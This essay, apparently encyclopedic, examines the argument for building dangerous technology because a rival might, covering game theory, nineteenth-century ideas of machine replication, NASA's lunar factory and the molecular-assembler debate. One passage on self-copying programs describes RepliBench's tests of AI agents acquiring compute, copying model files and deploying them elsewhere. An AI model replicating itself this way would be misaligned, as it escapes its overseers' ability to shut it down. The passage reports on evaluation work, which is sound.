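# Building a dangerous technology because a rival might build it first: self-replicating machines, nuclear weapons, human cloning and advanced AI

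## The argument that a rival will build it first

The race argument is that we should build a dangerous technology because a rival will otherwise build it first. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which raised the prospect of a German atomic bomb, is a famous early case. Scientists, generals and company founders have since argued the same way about hydrogen bombs, missiles and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them concede that the technology is dangerous, and many would prefer that nobody built it. But they argue that someone will build it even if they don't, so the only open question is who builds it first.

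The argument has five premises, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. People can build the technology.
2. A rival is building it, or soon will.
3. It would be worse for the rival to have it first than for us to have it first.
4. Our building it does not itself make the rival build, or add to the danger.
5. No agreement could stop both sides.

Evidence for the first premise comes from science and engineering. A working prototype is conclusive. Without one, calculations from known physical laws may show that a device is possible, but the case for racing also depends on when it could be built, and the calculations don't show whether anyone could make it within ten years or a hundred.

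Intelligence services can test the second premise by looking for money, materials, factories, specialists who stop publishing and, above all, a decision by someone in authority, since a state can have the physicists and the ore and still decide against a bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a July 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends hard intelligence work before any crash programme, while accepting that not every such programme is a mistake. It uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's idea of "suboptimal arming", a build-up that poorly fits the threats a state faces. A rival's progress is harder to judge when the technology is software. A factory is hard to hide, but a government can fake progress in AI fairly easily, as the engineer Missy Cummings has pointed out, and other countries may then spend heavily to match something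 that does not exist.

Testing the third premise requires comparing two futures. The comparison depends on what the rival could do with a lead, how long the lead would last, and whether the danger lies in the owner's intentions or in the technology itself. If the main hazard is an accident that would kill owner and rival alike, building it first is worth much less.

Dates are the best evidence on the fourth premise. If the rival's programme began or grew after it learned of ours, or used results taken from ours, the premise is doubtful. The relevant facts for the fifth are whether anyone proposed an agreement, what happened to the proposal, and whether either side could have caught the other cheating. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one condition for cooperation between states. A state has to detect a violation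 before it can respond, and in arms control, checking for violations is called verification.

### The security dilemma

Builders easily overlook the fourth premise, because they know their own intentions and assume that others know them too. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. What one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and provokes a response. This can happen even when both states want only to be left alone.

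Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy could seize German colonies and shipping in any quarrel, as the Germans knew well.

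Jervis also found a simple example of the race argument in a British army memorandum of 1903. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared three outcomes. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He concluded that the balance favoured building. Nicholson left out the fourth outcome, in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that the omission strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own reckoning, that outcome would have left Britain as secure as if both had built, without the expense of a railway.

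### Two games with different answers

In a game-theoretic model that includes the missing outcome, two sides each choose whether to build or refrain, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 3 |
| We build, the rival refrains | 4 | 2 |
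| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| We refrain, the rival builds | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the payoff for building alone. A monopoly is the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it is worth less than mutual restraint. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. A government might prefer mutual restraint to a monopoly if the weapon is expensive and dangerous to keep, and if it wants the weapon only as protection against a rival who has it.

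Let *p* be the probability that the rival builds. In the prisoner's dilemma, refraining yields 3(1 − *p*) on average, and building yields 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 4 − 3*p*. Building therefore yields 1 more than refraining for any *p*, so both sides build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

In the stag hunt, refraining still yields 3 − 3*p*, but building yields 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Building is better only when 2 − *p* is greater than 3 − 3*p*, which happens when *p* exceeds one half. At a 30 per cent chance that the rival builds, refraining is worth 2.1 and building 1.7. At 70 per cent, refraining is worth 0.9 and building 1.3, so building is now the better choice even though the payoffs are the same.

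Someone with the payoffs of a one-off prisoner's dilemma would build even if certain that the rival was not building, so the race argument does not give their real reason. Someone who sincerely says "we build only because they will" has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and ought to stop on learning that the rival has stopped or never started. How builders reacted to such news is therefore good evidence of which game they thought they were playing.

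The threshold of one half comes from the chosen numbers. It depends on how much a state loses by refraining while its rival builds, a loss Jervis regards as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If the payoff for refraining alone falls from 0 to −5, building becomes better as soon as *p* exceeds one seventh. If it rises to 0.5, the threshold rises to two thirds. Jervis notes that the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb was partly about the size of this loss. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. A state with a margin can also wait to see what the other does, whereas a state that expects ruin will act on thin evidence, which is often wrong.

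The danger of the technology itself favors refraining. If the payoff when both build falls below 0, the game is no longer a stag hunt, and refraining is better whatever the rival does. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if AI would certainly kill everyone, a rival's pursuit of it gives nobody a reason to build it too. Her formal models are part of a larger literature on AI races.

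The chance that the rival will build, *p*, depends partly on what the rival expects us to do, so beliefs about a rival can be self-fulfilling. If each side puts the other's chance of building at 60 per cent, both build, and each then takes the other's programme as proof that it was right to build. Jervis observes that merely voicing suspicion can start this process. Repeated dealings help, because a side that builds now can expect the other to respond later. Even a prisoner's dilemma then becomes something like a stag hunt, in which each side would give up its freedom to build if it were sure the other would too. The outcome can therefore depend on what each side believes about the other.

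### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals use the same reasoning, usually about whether to take a job. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes up research on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would be better off without such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or gas-chamber overseer, since there will always be another applicant. But he finds it very hard to refute if acts are judged by the difference they make.

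He thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a proper description of the act must include that someone else is waiting to do it, and asking the question then leads to the same answer as before. Ignoring how others will behave can be much worse, because a state in a balance of terror might conclude that everyone ought to disarm, then do so alone and face annihilation.

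Glover is more hopeful about counting the consequences more fully. A scientist who refuses the work can look for useful research that his replacement might never have chosen. Refusing on principle also slightly reduces the field's prestige among colleagues who respect him, whereas accepting would add to it. Some effects of this kind reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. His example is a run on a currency, in which falling confidence drives off buyers, which lowers confidence further. A weapons programme could plausibly grow in the same way, because each new participant makes it slightly more likely that someone else will build the weapon.

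Glover argues that people are responsible for their share of a collective harm, even when that share is too small to notice. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. Troubled by conscience, they return the next week, and each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go as hungry as before. The same reasoning would apply to a scientist who says his contribution is too small to matter because it brings a weapon forward by only a few days, provided that other people's few days add up.

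If the full count still favours taking the job, Glover accepts that conclusion. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had argued for giving more weight to what a person does himself. In his best-known example, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveller shoots one of them. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller must shoot, though he did not claim that he must refuse. His reason was that someone who treats his own horror as just one more unpleasant feeling to be weighed has lost his integrity. Glover replied that people can revise a moral feeling without losing their integrity, and that putting one's own purity ahead of nineteen lives is caring too much about oneself. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, raises a related objection to Glover's treatment of fairness, which is that he assumes only the effect on others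 counts, and a person who cares about fairness denies that assumption.

For rival states, the dispute often need not get that far, because the replacement that Glover stipulates may not exist. A chemist can be fairly sure that the laboratory has other applicants, but a government that says "someone else will" is talking about a handful of other governments, and it may be wrong about all of them.

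### Is the technology coming anyway?

A stronger version of the race argument doesn't depend on any particular rival. If every feasible technology is invented sooner or later, restraint only changes who invents it. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents a careful version of this idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He reasons that general progress makes neglected routes easier, until even a tiny effort is enough.

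Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people could develop one but never did. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it, and that funding decisions can affect when it arrives. The conjecture therefore supports the race argument less than it seems to. It doesn't specify when a technology will be developed or by whom, so it could be true even if nobody built a particular weapon for three hundred years.

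Grace disputes that technology follows a fixed path. She argues that people pursue very few of the machines they could make, and often go slowly even on valuable ones. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Inattention can also slow a technology down. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also objects when people treat a delay as no delay because it isn't permanent.

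Her research group, AI Impacts, has tried to collect such cases systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) looks for technologies that some actor passed up, despite a large expected gain, out of concern for harms that would not fall directly on that actor. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), three investigated cases come with rough estimates of the value forgone:

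- Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments that would have to come first.
- Nuclear power, in some countries: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents elsewhere served as warnings.
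- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the case of COVID-19. AI Impacts blames ethics boards that answer for the harm a trial does but not for the harm of delay.

The estimates span a factor of ten, and a project that looks only for restraint cannot show how common restraint is. Still, a few sound cases are enough to refute the claim that large incentives always overcome restraint. It is less clear whether these cases apply to a race. Germany could give up nuclear power without fearing that France would use its reactors against it, and ethics boards were not competing with an enemy. Several cases are also delays, which Bostrom's conjecture allows.

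Weapons would be a closer test, but Grace wonders whether states have held back from some weapons just because they are not very useful. Her better example is human cloning and genetic alteration. She believes these would make a country more competitive, and as far as she knows hardly any country pursues them, although countries have not explicitly agreed to abstain.

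## Self-replicating machines: how they would work and what exists

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, can make a working copy of itself from parts or materials around it. This matters to the race argument because each copy could make further copies, so a state that got one slightly before its rivals might soon have far more factories or weapons than they did. Nobody appears to have built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, but people have imagined giving up such machines since the nineteenth century.

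### Butler and the Erewhonians

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that people were creating their own successors. He expected machines to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But he thought machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own, since people would see a benefit in providing them. He advised destroying every machine at once, and argued that if people could not do this, it would prove they were already enslaved.

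It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him. Two years later Butler published another letter, which treated machines as extra limbs that had helped make people what they were.

Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown country, where a magistrate finds his watch, reacts with hatred and shows him a museum of broken engines and clocks. About four hundred years earlier, a professor had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would supplant the human race. They outlawed further inventions and destroyed all machinery that had been in use for 271 years or less, a cutoff they reached through a series of compromises.

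This is an early imagined case of relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology because it seems too dangerous. The Erewhonians give up a great deal, and the narrator judges them no more advanced than Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century. They live isolated behind their mountains, so they never have to deal with a neighbour that kept its steam engines. Butler treats people's dependence on machines as the obstacle to giving them up, and does not consider that a rival might keep them.

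*Erewhon* also contains the idea, which engineers later took up, that no single machine has to copy itself. Butler compared a complicated machine to a city or society, and pointed out that other machines already helped to produce nearly every machine in use.

### Von Neumann's design

Self-replication seems logically impossible at first. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. *Theoretical Background*, a historical survey within a NASA report on replicators, lists this among several common objections. Another is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, a factory can make cars, but no number of cars could make a factory.

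The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, found a way round both objections in the late 1940s. His design has four parts:

- A constructor builds whatever a description specifies, given a supply of parts.
- A copier duplicates a description without carrying it out.
- A controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- A description, stored on something like a tape, specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not specify itself.

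Let *M* stand for the three working parts together, and *d*(*M*) for their description. The machine begins as *M* + *d*(*M*) and reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a second *M*. This new machine is complete except that its tape is blank, so it does nothing.
2. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second *d*(*M*).
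3. The controller puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on.

There are now two machines, each consisting of *M* + *d*(*M*), and each can repeat the process. The regress never starts because the description does not need to contain a description of itself. The constructor follows the description as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

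A living cell uses its DNA in the same two ways. It translates the DNA sequence, through a related molecule called RNA, into the proteins that carry out most of the cell's functions. It also copies the sequence before it divides, whatever the sequence specifies. Von Neumann published an outline of his machine in 1951, two years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA.

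A universal constructor would share a weakness with living cells, which carry out foreign instructions. A virus uses this weakness to make a cell manufacture more viruses until the cell bursts. A universal constructor would likewise follow whatever tape it was given. It might make only bicycles with one tape, but with another it might make copies of itself that also carried the copying instructions. *Theoretical Background* says this process could become "explosive".

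Von Neumann described a physical version only informally, as a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and continues until it has found and joined everything it needs. Because the parts are already made, this description leaves out most of the engineering. In an extreme case, a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would count as a self-replicator.

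Von Neumann gave a rigorous proof for a more abstract version. He worked with an endless grid of cells, as suggested by Stanislaw Ulam, another mathematician from the bomb project. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann showed how to arrange cells into a computer with an arm that can build any inactive pattern in blank cells. The pattern can be a copy of the whole machine, which the arm then activates.

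The proof shows that self-replication is not contradictory and that a machine need not be more complex than what it makes. It is much weaker evidence that people could build a useful replicator. In the grid, even moving an object means deleting it in one place and recreating it in another, and nothing has to be mined, smelted or repaired.

### The lunar factory

NASA made the most serious attempt to turn the theory into engineering. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces it to a 1979 workshop on the agency's future, where a working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. This would have taken 6,000 years if a factory made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it built more factories first.

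The gap comes from the assumed growth in capacity. The ordinary plant would produce about 167 tons of cells a year. If it instead doubled its capacity every year, it would be equivalent to 4,096 plants after twelve years, enough to make the million tons in about another eighteen months.

Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, became an enthusiast and claimed in a 1979 speech that the technology was already available and that development might take a decade or so. NASA held a ten-week summer study in 1980, whose leaders at first decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems because they considered them too controversial. Frosch visited and insisted that someone look at them, and four participants, including Robert Freitas, broke away to do so. The book's account of the episode therefore comes partly from an advocate.

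NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a plan to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon by rocket. The factory would have to use local resources and established methods of processing them. The study team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much, and provisionally assumed that the factory would copy itself in one year. Robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a foundation and strip-mine the surrounding area. One part of the factory would extract metals and other materials from the soil, another would make them into components, and a third would assemble those into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply power. The team considered its numbers for individual subsystems crude estimates, intended to show that the idea was feasible in principle.

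Freitas and Merkle distinguish two ways a self-replicating system could multiply. A single machine could make a complete copy of itself, as a bacterium does, or a collection of specialised machines could jointly make more of every machine in the collection. The detailed lunar design used the second method, which is close to Butler's city of machines. To be useful, either kind of system would also have to make something other than itself. Merkle sees replication as merely a way to make things cheaply.

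### Closure and doubling

The hardest requirement is what engineers call closure. A factory has full closure if it can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs to operate. A factory that makes 90 per cent of its own mass has 90 per cent closure by mass, and someone has to supply the rest. Mass can be misleading, because computer chips weigh almost nothing but take elaborate machines to make. The lunar team allotted about 7 tons of the seed to electronics manufacturing alone. Living cells achieve closure by making their own parts from simple nutrients, which is one reason some biologists fear mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

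The table shows the growth of a 100-ton factory that doubles every year. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that every new factory needs 10 tons of imported parts.

| Years | Factories | Total mass (tons) | Parts imported so far (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 310 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 10,230 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million | about 10.5 million |

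If each factory builds one copy of itself a year, a single factory becomes 2ⁿ factories after *n* years, or 1,024 after ten. If only the first factory could make copies, still at one a year, there would be eleven. The total is very sensitive to the doubling time. If doubling took two years, there would be 32 factories after ten years.

Replication would be faster still if all the existing factories worked together on each new one. The seed would take a year to make the first copy, the two factories would then take half a year to make another, three would take a third of a year, and so on. After ten years there would be more than 12,000 factories, with a combined output of over a million tons a year.

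The imports column shows why the last few per cent of closure matter. By the tenth year the factories would have needed more than a hundred times the mass of the original seed in parts from Earth. If rockets could deliver only 100 tons of parts a year, the system could add only ten factories a year, however many it already had. Its growth would then be linear, and people could stop it by stopping the rockets. Freitas and Merkle have suggested keeping control of a replicator by regulating its supplies or its control system. According to *More Recent Developments*, a survey of replicator research since the 1960s, they also recommended that the law prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe.

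Growth would slow in any case as the factories used up good sites and materials. Factories packed together on a flat surface would also block one another. If only those at the edge had room to expand, the number of factories would grow roughly with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

These calculations bear on the third premise of the race argument, that it would be worse for a rival to have the technology first. If the number of factories doubles every year, a country with a one-year lead always has twice as many as its rival, and the absolute gap keeps growing. But if the rival starts a year late with a design that doubles every ten months, it catches up six years after the leader started and is ahead from then on. Being first is decisive only if the leader can use its advantage before a rival with a better design catches up, or if it can stop the rival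 from building at all.

None of this set off a race. The team had proposed starting with a computer and mechanical arms that would assemble another computer and set of arms from ready-made modules. Later versions would work from smaller components, and eventually the arms would build the machines that make the components. But Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the plan. One of the four breakaway members also applied to NASA for a follow-up study, but nothing seems to have come of it. Freitas and Merkle report that the study inspired a similar one by Japan's space agency, though that was far short of a programme to build the machines. NASA's new managers apparently did not judge the idea too dangerous, so their decision not to fund it was not relinquishment either.

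### Machines in the laboratory

More than four decades have passed since Frosch gave his estimate of a decade or so. The easiest way to judge progress on physical replicators is by how much their surroundings supply. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse formalised this idea in 1967, using the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a replicator needs from outside, including energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The simpler the frame, the more truly the machine replicates itself. Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine as a first step, but *More Recent Developments* records that he abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

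The earliest physical demonstrations of self-replication date from the 1950s, when the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made blocks that, when shaken in a tray, hooked together in the same pattern as a linked pair he had placed among them. Later researchers built versions with magnets, electromechanical units and, in the 2000s, programmable robotic modules. All of these showed real copying, but the researchers had to make the modules first. The systems also needed specialised surroundings and a lot of time to produce each copy.

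3D printing instead starts with simpler materials and makes parts from them. The RepRap project, started by the British engineer Adrian Bowyer, produced printers that can print many of their own plastic components, though people still have to buy the motors and electronics and put the machine together. *More Recent Developments*, which covers work up to about 2019, found that printers could not yet produce a complete robot without help, because a robot needs so many different materials. Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on replicators for the Moon, considers printing a motor a key hurdle. He sees many problems but no fundamental barrier, which was also roughly NASA's position in 1980. Other engineers have tried to simplify the task by using fewer types of parts, and one group designed a system with just thirteen.

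So a physical replicator with high closure remains a design problem. The fear of a runaway "gray goo" came from molecular assemblers, which would build copies of themselves molecule by molecule. These are even further from a working prototype.

### Programs that copy themselves

Software replicators have existed for decades because computers supply almost everything they need. A program only has to get its code onto an existing computer and run there, and computers copy data routinely. Computer viruses appeared in the 1970s. In November 1988, a program by Robert Morris became one of the first worms, or self-spreading programs, to travel across the internet, and it did widespread damage.

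Programs that copy themselves imperfectly can also evolve. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a simulated environment in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Some copies contained random errors, and programs that copied themselves faster became more common. Parasites that Ray had not designed also evolved. They were too short to reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. However, experiments of this kind eventually stop producing much that is new, and by the end of the 2010s none had shown the open-ended novelty of biological evolution.

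AI agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer, might replicate more flexibly than a worm because they can try another approach when one fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the skills this requires with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include obtaining computing power, copying the files that make up an AI model, and setting the model up on a new machine. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

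That is rapid progress, but completing all the tasks in sequence is harder than completing each one separately. If replication took five steps and an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. An agent that could retry failed steps would do better, but one on a real network might face defenders trying to shut it down. Even if an agent succeeded, the number of copies could keep doubling only while they could find more computers to run on, and large AI models need specialised chips that people still have to manufacture.

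## Molecular assemblers: the arms race that was predicted and did not start

A molecular assembler is a proposed molecule-sized machine that would build things, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in the 1980s. He argued that the first state to have assemblers could gain overwhelming military power, and other writers later predicted an arms race to build them. There is no public evidence that such a race began, and nobody appears to have built an assembler.

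### Drexler's case for keeping the lead

An assembler would be something like von Neumann's constructor at the scale of molecules. A few assemblers could multiply into trillions and then make products cheaply from ordinary materials. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler expected assemblers to bring great benefits, including cheap spaceflight and tiny machines that could repair human cells, but he also saw two dangers.

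One danger was an accident in which replicators tough enough to live in the open might crowd out natural plants and bacteria. Drexler thought they could destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the "gray goo" problem.

The other danger was conquest. Drexler accepted that a country might reasonably give up nuclear weapons, because an enemy could not use bombs to occupy its territory or rule its people, who could go on resisting. He thought resistance would be useless against a state with assemblers and advanced AI. He therefore wanted the democracies to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and he explained why the world could not just agree to stop developing these technologies.

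He argued that a scientist who refused the work would make no difference, because others would do it. A national ban could succeed only where the public had power over the government, so it would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He considered a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but still almost impossible. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes, which gives negotiators something definite to prohibit, but biochemistry leads to assemblers in small, mostly useful steps, with no obvious place to stop. Inspectors also have a fair chance of finding a reactor, whereas replicators would be microscopic. One power could try to impose a ban by force, but it would have to conquer countries with nuclear weapons, and everyone would then have to trust the conqueror.

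This is the race argument, but Drexler was more careful than most of its proponents about the fourth premise, that our building the technology does not make the rival build it or add to the danger. He advised against an all-out unilateral programme because too many people would work on it for too long to keep it secret, and the Soviet leadership might decide to attack while it still could. He did not trust a balance of power either. Countries had survived being several years behind in earlier weapons, but he thought being one day behind with fast replicators could be fatal.

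Drexler's plan was for the democracies to stay far enough ahead to be careful, since a leader who expected to lose the race might panic. The "leading force", his name for whoever got assemblers first, would keep early replicators in isolated laboratories. It would design them to stop after a fixed number of copies, or to need a synthetic "vitamin" unavailable outside the laboratory. It would then offer the public limited assemblers, which could make houses and computers but not weapons, so that other groups had less reason to develop their own. Scientists who needed more freedom would use a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. A charge would incinerate the contents if anyone tried to break in. The leading force might also destroy the records of how it had made the first assemblers.

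Drexler expected these measures only to delay the danger. His permanent solution was "active shields", automated defences that would find and attack dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He admitted that a dangerous replicator would be far easier to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so there would be a period of danger whoever was in the lead.

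The plan also required rivals to stay calm. Drexler wanted institutions open enough to reassure the Soviet Union, perhaps with a role for Soviet scientists, and he thought Soviet leaders would see no advantage in attacking if nobody threatened their control of their own territory. But he expected that if the leading force doubted the outcome of an arms race, it would probably use its temporary superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. A government that foresaw this would have a motive to attack first, and Drexler himself had raised that objection to a unilateral programme.

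### Gubrud on rivals of equal strength

Drexler thought the leading force would probably have a large advantage for a while. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that a decisive lead was unlikely. He expected assemblers to cost far more to develop the sooner a country wanted them. The United States might spend a huge sum to get them a few years ahead of others, but countries that could not afford a Manhattan Project would get them not long afterwards.

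Gubrud therefore concentrated on rivals with roughly equal technology, and considered two kinds of stability that strategists had studied during the Cold War. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, which gives each side a reason to speed up. A crisis is unstable if the side that mobilises or attacks first will be better off in the fighting that follows. He concluded that assemblers would make both arms races and crises unstable.

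The arms race would be unstable because a side that started late would fall far behind as production doubled. If both sides double their replicators every *T* hours, and one starts *d* hours after the other, the leader has 2^(*d*/*T*) times as many. Gubrud suggested that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A fifteen-minute delay would then matter as much as a year's delay with the lunar factory, and an hour's delay would leave the rival with sixteen times as many replicators. He thought an advantage of even a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

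The advantage would not last, because replication slows when materials or energy run out. Gubrud thought this could happen within hours. A side with similar resources that started an hour late would reach its own limit about an hour after the leader. He expected the leader to feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it. A country with inferior technology might start building early and in secret for the same reason.

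A crisis would be unstable even after both sides had finished building. Gubrud's clearest examples were the oceans and the space near Earth, which nobody owns and where the two forces would mingle. The more machines there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy, and the less time an attack would take. One side could order all its machines to strike at the same moment, and the other could not send a warning faster than light. Nuclear weapons might still deter such an attack, but Gubrud thought shelters, interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs could weaken that deterrent, or that governments would respond by building hundreds of thousands of warheads.

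Gubrud thought it implausible that any nation would ever gain a decisive lead, but he considered the fear that one might the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. This is a severe form of the security dilemma, because the same machines could make tractors or missiles, and a government might have only hours to find out which its neighbour was making.

Gubrud applied the same reasoning to AI, in an early use of the term "artificial general intelligence". By this he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military task. He did not require them to be conscious. He argued that people had limited earlier arms races because they get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars. Fully automated industry would not have this limit, and it could reproduce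 itself, though more slowly than assemblers. AI might therefore lead to much the same dilemma even if assemblers never worked.

But Gubrud was describing a possible future. No country led the race to develop assemblers, he wrote, "because there isn't any race and no one is even close". He expected one to begin when assemblers seemed achievable in about five years of effort. He predicted that until then, without a threat like the one that had motivated the atomic bomb project, scepticism would prevail and researchers would have to justify their work with immediate results.

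Gubrud was more hopeful than Drexler about verification. He thought inspectors might miss a laboratory but could confirm that a country was not producing weapons in huge quantities or preparing the facilities to do so. But a country that can arm itself in a day could do so soon after passing an inspection. Gubrud accepted that weak controls would probably collapse in a serious crisis, and thought that states would ultimately need a common security system.

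### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed stopping instead. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he wrote that *Engines of Creation* had impressed him in the 1980s, but that physicists had then convinced him nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when he learned that electronics made from individual molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

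Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could involve self-replication. He also feared that small groups would eventually need only knowledge to misuse them, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He called for relinquishment, meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.

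Joy compared his colleagues with the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Fear of Hitler had driven that project, but Joy was struck by how naturally it continued after Germany's defeat, and he suspected momentum was the real reason. The developers of the new technologies had no such enemy, and Joy thought they were working out of habit, desire, economic pressure and a competitive need to know. He was denying the second premise of the race argument, that a rival is building the technology or soon will. But he thought a race could easily develop and would then be very hard to end.

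Joy took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he attributed to a fear that others could easily copy them. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses. Inspectors would need access to businesses and computer networks, companies would want new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. He did not say what a country should do if another refused to take part.

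His critics focused on that gap. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real, but argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that banning a whole field would only push it underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. He also thought a ban impractical, because nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts in all kinds of industry and had no central project to cancel.

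Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. He estimated their damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks, and credited the defences people had developed. He expected a far more vigorous response to replicators that could kill. But people learned to defend against computer viruses by surviving many attacks, and they might not survive the first serious outbreak of gray goo.

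The philosopher Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, a group that advocated using technology to overcome human limits. He put the chances of a global ban at practically zero, because six billion people would not all give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought a partial ban would disarm responsible countries, so he wanted open societies to speed up. He also considered it unethical to give up the new technologies, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that they might cure.

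More's advice to speed up is a race argument without a specific rival. He expected hateful and authoritarian people to ignore a ban, but named no country or group that was developing assemblers. Even if some people would ignore a ban, concluding that everyone else should speed up also requires evidence that the violators could build assemblers without research that open societies had paid for and published.

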